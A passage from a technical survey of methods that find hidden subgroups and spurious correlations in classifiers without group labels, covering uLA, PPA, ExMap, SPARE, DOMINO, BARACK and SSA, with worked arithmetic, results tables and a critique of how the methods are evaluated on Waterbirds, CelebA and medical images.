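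The correction in the fourth step is called *logit adjustment*. If $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the model's score for class $y$ and $\hat b(x)$ is the proxy's prediction, training uses the probabilities

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(h_\theta(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat b(x))\big),$$

where $\hat p$ comes from counts on the training set and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose the proxy identified every Waterbirds background correctly. Of the images on land, 3,498 show landbirds and 56 show waterbirds, so with $\eta = 1$ the added term favours "landbird" by $\ln(3498/56)$, or 4.1. To get a waterbird on land right, the model's own scores must favour "waterbird" by more than that. The added term already accounts for the background, so the model gains most by learning about the bird. At test time the term is dropped.

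The same proxy can be used to validate a model without group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues sort the validation images into cells by true class and proxy prediction, which gives four cells for a two-class task. The cell of waterbirds that the proxy classifies as landbirds, for example, should consist mostly of waterbirds on land. They compute the model's accuracy in each cell and use either the average or the minimum as a score to choose the training epoch and all other settings.

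The score was tested on a version of CIFAR10 in which the type of image corruption correlates with the class in 99% of training images. Across many random settings, the correlation between the validation score and the true group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with a self-supervised proxy (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) and 0.69 with a supervised one (0.59 to 0.77). The intervals overlap, so the self-supervised proxy's advantage is likely but not certain.

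Without any group labels, uLA reached 86.5% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 47.2% for ERM. On Waterbirds it reached 86.1%, compared with 72.6% for ERM, but there the base network was pretrained on ImageNet, a labelled dataset, to match earlier work. The CelebA result is therefore better evidence for self-supervised features. Replacing the proxy with true gender labels made little difference on CelebA, which suggests that the proxy had recovered gender well.

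The proxy failed on a harder task with photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The class is the object's shape, and some combinations of shape and colour never occur in training. When each shape appeared with three of the six colours, uLA reached 80.5% group-balanced accuracy and ERM 47.7%, but using the true colours did much better. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's gain to the pretraining and call extracting the attribute an open problem. One difficulty is that the proxy can only output a shape, and each colour goes with several shapes, so a predicted shape doesn't identify a colour.

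The choice of self-supervised method also matters. On the corrupted CIFAR10 images, uLA had a group-balanced accuracy of 62.5% with MoCo, 59.7% with BYOL and 50.1% with Barlow Twins, compared with 25.8% for ERM. The pretrained network is also the starting point for the final model, so these differences don't come from the inferred groups alone.

### Vision-language features

CLIP and similar models learn to match images with their captions, so they have one encoder for images and one for text. Their image embeddings retain a lot of information about both objects and scenes, but that doesn't make a classifier trained on them robust. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP ResNet-50 features had a worst-group accuracy of only 7.9% on Waterbirds. The paper's method, PPA, uses the text encoder to infer groups.

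The idea is to remove what CLIP knows about the classes, so that a classifier has to use something else. The text encoder turns each class name into a vector, using a prompt such as "a photo of a waterbird." Let these vectors be the rows of a matrix $Z$. The projection

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1} Z$$

removes from an image embedding every component that lies along the class-name vectors. Zhu and colleagues train a linear classifier on the projected embeddings, with a correction for unequal class sizes. The images it gets wrong become the inferred minority of their class, as in JTT, so each class has two groups.

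They justify the projection with a result about linear regression. Let $\gamma$ be the weight on the spurious feature when all features are available, and $\gamma'$ its weight after the projection. Then

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s},$$

where $r_s$ is the spurious feature and $r_o$ is the contribution of the removed features, both after subtracting whatever the remaining core features can explain. The weight rises if the two are positively correlated. In an extreme case, the removed features determine the label completely, the remaining core features explain nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0. If labels and background are coded as ±1, the classes are equally common, and the background agrees with the label in 95% of images, $\gamma'$ is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. The classifier switches from the bird to the background.

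On the Waterbirds training set, the inferred minority contained about 102 images, including 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the worst group. This gave a recall of 80.4% and a precision of 44.3%. JTT's error set, computed on the same CLIP features, had a similar recall of 78.6% but a precision of only 24.1%. The errors of CLIP's zero-shot predictions, which need no training, had a recall of 46.4% and a precision of 15.6%.

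Zhu and colleagues also measured what the projection contributes to the final model. The table shows worst-group accuracy. All results use CLIP ResNet-50 and the same robust training.

| Groups | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred without the projection | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Inferred with the projection | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| True groups | 86.8% | 91.5% |

The projection closes about half of the gap to true groups on Waterbirds and nearly all of it on CelebA. BiT also helps most on CelebA, where an ordinary classifier's errors predict gender poorly.

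PPA depends on class names that the text encoder represents well and whose vectors don't contain the spurious attribute. Removing the vector for "waterbird", for example, may also remove some information about water. Zhu and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so these results still relied on group labels.

### Signals from the network's behaviour

One can cluster examples by how a network makes its predictions, rather than by what it represents. This discards attributes that don't affect the prediction, which helps when the aim is to find the shortcut the network relies on.

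**Explanation heatmaps.** *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) clusters heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. It computes them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which splits the network's output score among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. It then shrinks the heatmaps, clusters those of all classes together, and treats each combination of cluster and class as a group. Clustering each class separately gave worse results in the paper's experiments. *ExMap* uses the groups to retrain the network's last layer on the validation set.

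ExMap does only slightly better than GEORGE's feature clusters when both are followed by the same last-layer retraining, with 92.5% against 91.7% on Waterbirds and 84.4% against 83.3% on CelebA. Most of ExMap's large lead over the original GEORGE therefore can't come from the heatmaps.

The Waterbirds figure is even weaker evidence about the quality of the clusters. Its validation set is balanced between backgrounds within each class, so even if the clusters were a random split, the background would not help the retrained last layer predict the class. The CelebA comparison is more informative because its validation set has only 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women.

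Heatmaps have a clearer advantage when there are two shortcuts. In the image dataset UrbanCars, both the background and an object beside the car correlate with the type of car. When both were unusual for the type of car, accuracy fell by 69.0 points with ERM, 63.4 with feature clusters, 30.7 with ExMap and 14.2 with true group labels. The two shortcuts occupy different parts of the picture, a difference that heatmaps record.

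Heatmaps should be less useful for a property with no particular location, such as the colour of a digit, and on coloured digits ExMap beat feature clusters by only 0.8 points. Chakraborty and colleagues show that their retrained model fails on pictures in which people or other birds surround the bird.

**Early outputs.** A spurious attribute is often easier to learn than the real one, so a network's outputs may reflect it at the start of training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a method called SPARE, which trains a network for an epoch or two, clusters each class by the network's outputs, and samples small clusters more often in a second training run.

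Their theory covers a network with one hidden layer, which behaves almost like a linear model at first. After $t$ steps, the contributions of a spurious feature $v_s$ and of the core feature $v_c$ of class $c$ grow roughly as

$$t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t\,\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}.$$

Here $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the examples with the spurious feature in class $c$ and in the other class, $n_c$ is the size of class $c$, and $n$ is the size of the training set. For water backgrounds in Waterbirds, $n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}$ is 1,057 − 184 = 873, while there are 1,113 waterbirds. The background can therefore outweigh the bird only if $\lVert v_s\rVert^2$ is at least 1.3 times $\lVert v_c\rVert^2$. A weaker background signal can still separate the groups. A water background pushes the output towards "waterbird" and a land background pushes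 it away, so the outputs for the two groups of waterbirds differ, as long as noise doesn't hide the difference.

SPARE reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA. Part of this accuracy comes from its sampling scheme, since its Waterbirds clusters gave 87.6% with group DRO as the second stage. That is still 11.4 points more than GEORGE. However, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues chose the epoch by how well the clusters recovered the true groups on validation data, and GEORGE did not use the true groups this way.

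On CelebA, they clustered the feature embeddings after one epoch instead of the outputs, because this improved worst-group accuracy the most. These clusters followed gender more closely than hair colour. So a network trained on hair colour can yield the right groups on CelebA, and GEORGE's clusters were poor because of when and how it extracted the features as well as what the network was trained on.

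The most realistic test of SPARE used nine broad classes from ImageNet, with no known shortcut and no group labels. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the clusters from epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 and noticed that green leaves had become a cue for "insect", which led the network to misclassify frogs. When they later labelled the backgrounds by hand, they found that SPARE's clusters had recovered 92.8% of the minority images, compared with 85.4% for GEORGE and 82.6% for JTT, even though the other methods could use the new labels for tuning.

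**Sensitivity to blurring.** Signals from early in training require choosing the right epoch. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead proposes blurring each training image and checking whether a fully trained network's predicted class changes. In each class, the images whose prediction changes form one group and the rest form the other. A second network then trains on equal samples from all four groups.

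| Waterbirds training images | Total | Prediction flips |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 belonged to a minority group, for a precision of 36.6% and a recall of 70.4%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true group labels.

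Kumar argues that the network memorizes the exceptions one by one and that memorized predictions are fragile. A simpler explanation may be that the blur hides the bird but leaves the background, because it removes fine detail and keeps coarse shapes and colours. Predictions would then flip wherever the bird and the background indicate different labels, with or without memorization. If so, the test would miss a shortcut that consists of fine detail, such as a small object or a texture. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because Kumar used one dataset and one random seed and didn't vary the amount of blur.

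All the behavioural signals fail if the network doesn't rely on the attribute in question. Those based on errors or early learning also work only if the minority is hard to learn, and Garg and colleagues list easy-to-learn minority features as a failure case for their own method.

### Choosing without group labels

Published accuracies don't show which representation is best, because the methods also differ in their networks, second stages and use of group labels for tuning.

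| Method | Source of the groups | Validation group labels used for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Task-trained features | No | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| GEORGE with BiT | Pretrained features | No | Below 76.2% | 87.3% |
| uLA | Linear classifier on frozen features | No | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| PPA | CLIP features without class directions | Yes | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| ExMap | Heatmaps | No | 92.5% | 84.4% |
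| SPARE | Early outputs or features | Yes | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| Blurring | Flipped predictions | No | 80.8% | – |

Using an internal score such as the silhouette would have led to the wrong choice of representation on CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues found that BiT clusters had much lower silhouette scores than task-trained clusters on every dataset, including CelebA, the one dataset where the BiT clusters matched the true groups far better.

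One reason is that silhouette scores depend heavily on the number of dimensions. For example, two round clusters might have centres 10 units apart and a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. In one dimension, two points from the same cluster are on average 1.1 units apart and two points from different clusters are 10 units apart, so the silhouette is about 0.89. In 2,048 dimensions, the noise from all the dimensions increases these distances to about 64.0 and 64.8, and the silhouette falls to 0.01, although the centres are still 10 units apart. It is therefore unfair to compare the silhouette of GEORGE's one-dimensional loss component with that of BiT's 2,048 dimensions.

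A silhouette score also measures only how compact and well separated the clusters are. If an embedding neatly separated bamboo forest from broadleaf forest, the score would be high, but the clusters would not help find waterbirds on land. The score is more defensible for choosing the number of clusters within one representation than for choosing between representations.

The accuracy of an ordinary (ERM) classifier on each cluster is a more relevant signal. On CelebA, the classifier's accuracy on its worst cluster was 56.7% with task-trained clusters and 33.9% with BiT clusters, while its true worst-group accuracy was 40.3%. Choosing the clustering with the lowest worst-cluster accuracy would therefore have led to BiT. This is a single case, and the rule can easily mislead. A cluster made up of the classifier's errors has an accuracy of zero by construction, and tiny clusters can have low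 accuracy by chance. The comparison makes sense only on held-out data, with clusters of reasonable size that don't depend on the classifier's mistakes.

Judging a robust model on the clusters it trained on is also risky. GEORGE's CelebA model scored 70.8% on the worst cluster from its task-trained representation, but only 53.7% on the true worst group. Groups from a different representation, such as uLA's cells, would give a more independent check.

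It is reasonable to cluster with two or three representations and look at sample images from each cluster, as Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues did with the insects. If the samples suggest an attribute, a small labelled validation set can show which clustering overlaps most with the true groups, as Sohoni and colleagues propose. On CelebA, labelling 30 images from each representation's candidate cluster for blond men would have been enough to compare precision. With task-trained features, about 4 of the 30 would be men, compared with about 28 for BiT. Estimating recall takes more labels, because men make up only 5.7% of blond faces, and finding 20 of them takes a random sample of about 350 blond faces.

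## Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Benchmarks score clusters against known attributes, even when the method is meant to find unknown weaknesses. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, looks for groups of errors that share a concept, but it is scored on how well it recovers known groups. In practice, a cluster may match no recorded attribute, and then it could be a real weakness of the classifier or an accident of the clustering.

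GEORGE, which clusters each class's embeddings, found an unlabelled subgroup in U-MNIST. The dataset was designed to test the rare digit 8, but 60% of runs also split the sevens into two clusters by handwriting style. Sohoni and colleagues often saw a small cluster, mostly of sevens with a bar through the stem. The classifier's accuracy on these was below 90%, compared with 93.9% on the worst of the ten labelled digits.

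### Coloured patches and biopsies

A more serious case comes from ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion images in which the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which is unrelated to the disease but makes those images easy to classify. GEORGE put benign images with and without a patch in different clusters over 99% of the time.

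In 70% of runs it also split the images without a patch. In one of the resulting clusters, at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The labelling scheme didn't include this subgroup. Sohoni and colleagues identified it afterwards from a field in the image records that states how doctors confirmed the diagnosis.

The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random malignant image a higher score than a random benign one. Each column uses a different set of benign images.

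| Training | All benign | No patch | Biopsy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 |
| GEORGE | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| Group DRO, true patch labels | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 |

The overall AUROC is an average over the benign subgroups, weighted by their size. ERM scores 0.922 on the 48% of benign images that have no patch, so it must score about 0.99 on the rest to reach 0.957 overall. The patches therefore raised the overall AUROC above the classifier's performance on the lesions that doctors find difficult.

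Sohoni and colleagues recommend taking the clusters into account when choosing the decision threshold. A single threshold chosen on all the images would produce a higher rate of false alarms among the biopsy lesions than overall, and raising the threshold to prevent those false alarms would miss more cancers.

Retraining on the clusters did not help. The AUROC on biopsy lesions hardly changed, and the overall AUROC fell by three points. By the same arithmetic as before, the AUROC on images with a patch fell from about 0.99 to 0.94. Group DRO with true patch labels didn't help either, and it barely reduced even the training loss on images without a patch. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these images are "inherently harder", in which case no choice of groups would fix the problem.

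The clusters were still useful for measurement. ERM's AUROC on its worst cluster was 0.893, much closer to its 0.875 on biopsy lesions than its overall AUROC was.

GEORGE often split the images with a patch further by the patch's colour. These clusters are also coherent, but the classifier's AUROC on images with a patch is about 0.99 as a whole, so it can't be performing badly on any common colour. A cluster is worth acting on only if its images look alike and the classifier performs worse on them.

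### Clustering on appearance and predictions together

On ISIC, GEORGE clustered embeddings alone and used the errors only afterwards. DOMINO, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*, uses embeddings and errors together. They had found that adding each example's loss to its embedding as an extra coordinate often failed, probably because one number has little influence among so many dimensions.

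DOMINO instead fits a mixture model with $k$ subgroups $S_1, \dots, S_k$. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of example $i$ from a pretrained model such as CLIP, $y_i$ its class label, and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. The fit maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

Each subgroup has a Gaussian distribution of embeddings, a distribution of labels and a distribution of predictions. The model treats embeddings, labels and predictions as independent within a subgroup.

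The weight $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. Suppose two subgroups, A and B, are the same size and have the same labels, and an image's embedding is $e^5$ (about 150) times as likely under A as under B. The classifier's prediction for the image has probability 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. With $\gamma = 1$, the prediction favours B by a factor of only 9, so the image is assigned to A. With $\gamma = 10$, the factor is $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, and the image is assigned to B. Raising $\gamma$ therefore favours subgroups with a consistent type of error over subgroups whose members look alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues use 10, and advise lowering it if the subgroups seem incoherent and raising it if the classifier does well on them.

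The mixture also produces subgroups on which the classifier is right, so DOMINO fits 25 subgroups and returns those where the distributions of labels and predictions differ most. It can also suggest a name for each. To do this, it subtracts the average embedding of the subgroup's main class from the subgroup's average embedding and finds the phrase whose CLIP embedding best matches the difference.

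Eyuboglu and colleagues tested DOMINO on 1,235 tasks with a known weak subgroup. It found the subgroup in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But on natural images where the weakness came from a spurious correlation, sorting examples by true class and predicted class worked better than DOMINO's mixture model. This fits with the success of JTT, which also relies only on errors.

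### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues applied DOMINO to chest X-rays and skin lesions in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025). They removed the class label from the objective so that the method could also sort new patients without a diagnosis. They fitted 15 subgroups on validation images and then assigned the test images to these subgroups.

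To choose $\gamma$, they plotted the *performance gap*, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups, and the *average purity*, which measures how well subgroups match known attributes. As $\gamma$ rose, the gap widened before purity declined, so they chose values just before purity dropped sharply, 10 for the X-rays and 50 for the skin lesions.

The most striking result was a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was only 5% accurate, so it must have classified at least 680 of the benign lesions as malignant. But the mixture groups images partly by prediction, and malignant lesions are rare in this dataset. A subgroup of images classified as malignant will therefore contain mostly false positives even if the images have nothing else in common.

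The same concern applies to a larger study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same method on 223,228 chest X-rays. The task was to detect an enlarged heart. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 discovered subgroups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups defined by metadata such as age, sex and type of image.

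The lowest accuracy comes from a subgroup in which the classifier called nearly every image positive. It detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2% of the normal ones, so its accuracy is roughly the share of enlarged hearts in the subgroup. The AUROC was also low, at 0.67, and this was the only significant AUROC difference in the study. It may partly result from how the subgroup was selected, since images with similarly high scores are harder to rank.

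Bissoto and colleagues validated the subgroups in four ways:

- **Significance tests.** They compared each subgroup with all other test images and corrected for the number of comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 discovered subgroups and 8 of the 17 metadata groups.
- **Metadata profiles.** For each subgroup they listed the attributes that were unusually common or rare in it. The strongest associations were with the way the image was taken, such as from the front or the side. Sex had only a mild influence.
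- **Artificial artifacts.** They added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to some X-rays, both correlated with the disease. The method isolated all four combinations, though the artifacts were strong by design.
- **Retraining.** One weak subgroup contained many patients with pacemakers. Group DRO with membership of this subgroup as the group label raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, which gives a sampling error of about 3 points, so the gain may be chance.

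The profiles left some subgroups unexplained. Two subgroups of side-view images had similar profiles but differed by 6 points in accuracy. One subgroup had no strong association with anything in the metadata. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that specialists examine such images for a property that it doesn't record, and that hospitals can meanwhile refer these patients for manual review.

They also repeated the analysis with embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text. The performance gaps were similar, but the subgroups differed. Four of the 15 were associated with lung disease, compared with none for ordinary CLIP. BiomedCLIP produced a subgroup of older patients in which the classifier found only 17% of enlarged hearts, but it did not reproduce the link with body mass index found with CLIP. A subgroup of patients with pacemakers appeared with both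 embeddings, which makes it more credible than a subgroup that depends on one.

### Telling a pattern from an accident

With enough candidate subgroups, some will have high error rates by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, address this with a procedure called JANUS, which they tested on the errors of a language model. For each yes/no property in a fixed list, such as whether a question is long, JANUS measures how much the error rate differs between examples with and without the property. It then shuffles the yes/no values among the examples to create *decoys*, which have no real connection to the errors.

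Suppose $R(\tau)$ of $L$ real properties and $D(\tau)$ of $K$ decoys show a difference of at least $\tau$. The estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}.$$

For example, if 6 of 10 real properties and 4 of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is 0.2/6, or about 3%. JANUS picks the smallest $\tau$ that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then requires each surviving difference to reappear on held-out examples in the same direction and with a size of at least 10 points.

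The held-out check matters more than the decoys. In simulated audits with no real patterns, using one benchmark's settings, JANUS selected at least one false pattern 23.0% of the time before the check and 8.5% after it. A standard correction for multiple tests had lower rates, 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after it.

Small audits can also miss large differences in error rate. JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, with samples of 150 and 115 questions. Repantis and colleagues calculate that, at these sizes, an error rate has to differ by about 36 to 47 points for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The chest X-ray study had 22,281 test images, so its main risk is a biased comparison rather than too little data.

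Held-out data alone doesn't remove that bias if the subgroup assignment uses the classifier's predictions. A better check is to describe the subgroup in words and then find examples that fit the description, whether or not the classifier gets them right. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs and asked them where an object detector was failing. The researchers then measured the detector's accuracy on a new sample of images matching each description, and counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that type of object.

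Of the descriptions based on DOMINO's subgroups, 73% were correct, compared with 35% of those based on random samples of errors. Descriptions were no more reliable when the subgroup was coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on discovered subgroups.

Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms select errors. A group of missed stop signs in snow looks like evidence that the detector fails on snowy stop signs, but it may have recognized most of the others. The students also interpreted the same images differently. The three who saw a given subgroup all agreed on its description in only 25% of cases.

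### Putting names to subgroups

A common complaint is that clusters have no names. Zhang et al. (2025) write in *GH-ESD* that DOMINO's subgroups are regions of an embedding space rather than concepts that people understand. Two methods from 2026 start from readable descriptions instead.

CAPRA, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Metadata*, is for medical images whose metadata is missing. It predicts named attributes, such as age range or image quality, from the image itself. A small set with true metadata serves to calibrate the predicted probabilities. CAPRA then gives attribute $k$ the weight

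$$\alpha_k = \frac{u_k \Delta_k}{\sum_b u_b \Delta_b},$$

where $u_k$ measures how reliably it can predict the attribute and $\Delta_k$ is the performance gap between the attribute's values. An attribute gets a large weight only if it is both predictable and associated with errors. Retraining then gives more weight to examples from the weak groups.

Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five robust training methods on three datasets, and worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was last-layer retraining on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. On retinal photographs, CAPRA's groups matched the attribute most associated with failure for 83.3% of images, compared with 37.4% for ExMap's heatmap clusters. On chest X-rays, ExMap's clusters matched for 84.2% of images and CAPRA's groups for 70.5%.

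A method that names its subgroups depends on someone to supply the names. CAPRA, for example, could not have found the crossed sevens unless "crossed" had been on its list of attributes.

UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), generates the descriptions automatically, but only for text. They object that GEORGE's cluster labels are "opaque numeric indices". In UNMASK, a language model reads training examples without their labels and writes possible patterns as Boolean expressions, short pieces of code that are true or false for any text. For example, an expression might test whether a sentence contains "never" or "no". UNMASK keeps an expression if it correlates with a class in one part of the data and again in another. Each expression it keeps defines groups by class and by whether the pattern is present.

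On CivilComments, the ten selected expressions covered six of the eight annotated identities, missing "male" and "female". Last-layer retraining on groups based on nine of those expressions gave 71.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 59.0% for ERM and a published 70.1% for hand-labelled groups. Groups based on the ten single words most associated with toxicity gave 64.8%. Those words were all insults, so they gave no information about identities.

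Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that Boolean expressions can't capture topic, style and other properties of meaning. Clustering an embedding could still detect them.

### Shared does not mean spurious

Even a subgroup with a clear name and a confirmed performance gap may not involve a spurious attribute, because a cluster shows only that its members resemble each other. In ISIC, the coloured patch is spurious because it is unrelated to the lesion. But lesions need a biopsy because they are hard to diagnose, and discouraging the classifier from using their features could do harm.

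For text, UNMASK directly tests whether a classifier relies on a pattern. A language model edits examples just enough to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the class associated with the pattern drops consistently, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier exploits. By this test, on MultiNLI, BERT, an older language model, exploited nine of ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa exploited six. One pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its class by ten in the data but had no reliable effect on either model.

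The same test on two sets of film reviews found no exploited patterns, although the words tested correlated strongly with the reviewers' verdicts. The words correlate because they express the verdict, and an edit that preserves the verdict presumably replaces them with something equivalent. The test is imperfect because edits sometimes change the correct label (six of 100 in a manual audit) and often remove several patterns together, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

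Images are harder to edit this cleanly, and Bissoto and colleagues claim only associations for their X-ray subgroups. They leave the interpretation to specialists because the right response depends on the property the subgroup shares. If that property is medically relevant, such as age or body mass index, recalibrating the classifier for the subgroup may be appropriate. If the angle of the X-ray distorts the apparent size of the heart, the patient may need another image. Retraining with the subgroup as a group label makes most sense for a property such as having a pacemaker, which can mislead the classifier about the size of the heart.

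## Spreading a few group annotations to the whole training set

Clustering is useful when nobody has identified the groups. If the attribute that defines them is known but mostly unlabeled, one can instead train a group predictor on a few annotated examples. BARACK, by Sohoni and colleagues, uses such a predictor to assign each unannotated training example to its most probable group. It then trains a new network with group DRO on the whole training set, using true group labels where they exist and inferred ones elsewhere.

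In the basic version, BARACK-Base, the predictor learns only from examples with a true group label. With eight per group on Waterbirds, it has only 32 images. Sohoni and colleagues therefore start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, vary the images with random crops and flips, and go through them 4,000 times. They train the predictor with group DRO so that it does not neglect any group. They use a second labelled set of the same size to choose the best epoch and settings, so the method needs twice as many annotations as it uses for training.

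### What the class label adds

Every training example already has a class label, and BARACK gives this label to the group predictor. BARACK then adds the logarithm of each group's share of the known class to the predictor's score for that group. A group from another class has a share of zero, so its score becomes minus infinity and the predictor can't output it.

The next table shows the effect on one image of a waterbird on land. The scores are invented, and the two waterbird groups are the same size in the labelled set.

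| Group | Score | Probability without the class | Probability given "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2.5 | 59% | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 22% | 62% |
| Waterbird on water | 1.0 | 13% | 38% |

When the predictor isn't given the image's class, it classifies the land correctly but gets the bird wrong, so it puts the image in a group that the class label rules out. Giving it the class means it only has to distinguish land from water, which it does correctly.

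When Sohoni and colleagues withheld the class label from the predictor, the final model's worst-group accuracy fell substantially on all four of their datasets, often by 10 points or more. On most of them, this was mainly because the predictor became less accurate, by up to 20 points on its worst group. On U-CIFAR10, however, the predictor lost only 1 to 5 points on its worst group, but the final model lost 8 to 11, probably because the predictor's errors became more harmful. Without the class label, the predictor can mistake an airplane for a bird, not just for another vehicle. The inferred groups then mix animals with vehicles, and group DRO works badly with groups that mix classes.

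With 32 labelled training examples per group, BARACK-Base gave these results, all in percent:

| Dataset | Group prediction, average | Group prediction, worst group | Final worst-group accuracy | Group DRO with all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | 94.6 | 87.7 | 96.9 | 98.6 |
| Waterbirds | 93.1 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| CelebA | 89.4 | 85.9 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| U-CIFAR10 | 83.5 | 67.9 | 94.5 | 97.0 |

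Running group DRO on the labelled examples alone gave 86.9% on Waterbirds and 76.6% on CelebA, so spreading the labels gained about 3 and 7 points. The quality of the predictor does not reliably indicate how close the final model comes to group DRO with true labels. U-CIFAR10 has by far the worst predictor, but its final model is 2.5 points short, compared with 5.5 points on CelebA.

### Learning from examples without group labels

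BARACK-Base trains its predictor only on the examples with group labels, then uses it to label the rest. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), the method of Nam and colleagues, also trains its predictor on the unlabelled examples. SSA's predictor estimates only the attribute $a$, such as the background, and the method combines this estimate with the known class $y$ to form the group $(y, \hat a)$. An inferred group therefore never contains an example from the wrong class.

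SSA uses half of the group-labelled set to train its predictors and the other half to tune them. It splits the unlabelled examples into three equal parts. For each part, SSA trains a separate predictor on the other two and uses it to label that part, so no predictor labels an example it has trained on.

The training loss has two terms. For an example with a true attribute label, it is the usual

$$\ell_{\text{sup}} = -\log \hat p(a \mid x),$$

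where $\hat p$ is the predictor's probability. For an example without one, SSA takes the predictor's own best guess $\hat a(x)$ as the label, provided that its probability is at least $\tau$:

$$\ell_{\text{unsup}} = \mathbf{1}\big\{\hat p(\hat a(x) \mid x) \ge \tau\big\}\cdot\big(-\log \hat p(\hat a(x) \mid x)\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.95$, a face to which the predictor assigns a 97% probability of being a woman's counts as a woman's face in training, while a face at 80% has no effect yet. Training on easy faces is meant to make the predictor confident about harder ones.

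After training, SSA drops the threshold and labels every example, even when its prediction is uncertain. It then runs group DRO on these inferred labels and uses the whole group-labelled set for validation.

### How the majority takes over

A predictor that learns from its own guesses can reinforce its mistakes, most of which are on minority groups. On CelebA, for example, Nam and colleagues used 5% of the validation set as the group-labelled set, which left only four blond men with true group labels for training the predictor.

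| Examples used to train the gender predictor | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a true gender label | 213 | 206 | 71 | 4 |
| Available without one | 47,750 | 44,617 | 15,240 | 906 |
| Entering with a fixed threshold, by inferred group | 45,897 | 43,201 | 15,344 | 712 |
| Entering with group thresholds, by inferred group | 501 | 528 | 681 | 716 |

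With a fixed threshold, 45,897 examples of the largest group entered training, compared with 712 examples predicted to be blond men, who made up less than 0.7% of the total. The predictor confidently labeled 15,344 blond faces as women, but only 15,240 blond women were available, so at least 104 of the 906 blond men must have entered training as women.

The gender predictor also learns a spurious correlation, between blond hair and being a woman. About 94% of blond faces in CelebA are women's, and the only four blond men with true gender labels provide little evidence against using hair color to predict gender. Majority examples pass the threshold early because they appear most often in training. Nearly all the blond ones are women, so training on them strengthens the correlation until some blond men pass the threshold labeled as women. The predictor then trains on those wrong labels, which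 reinforces the error.

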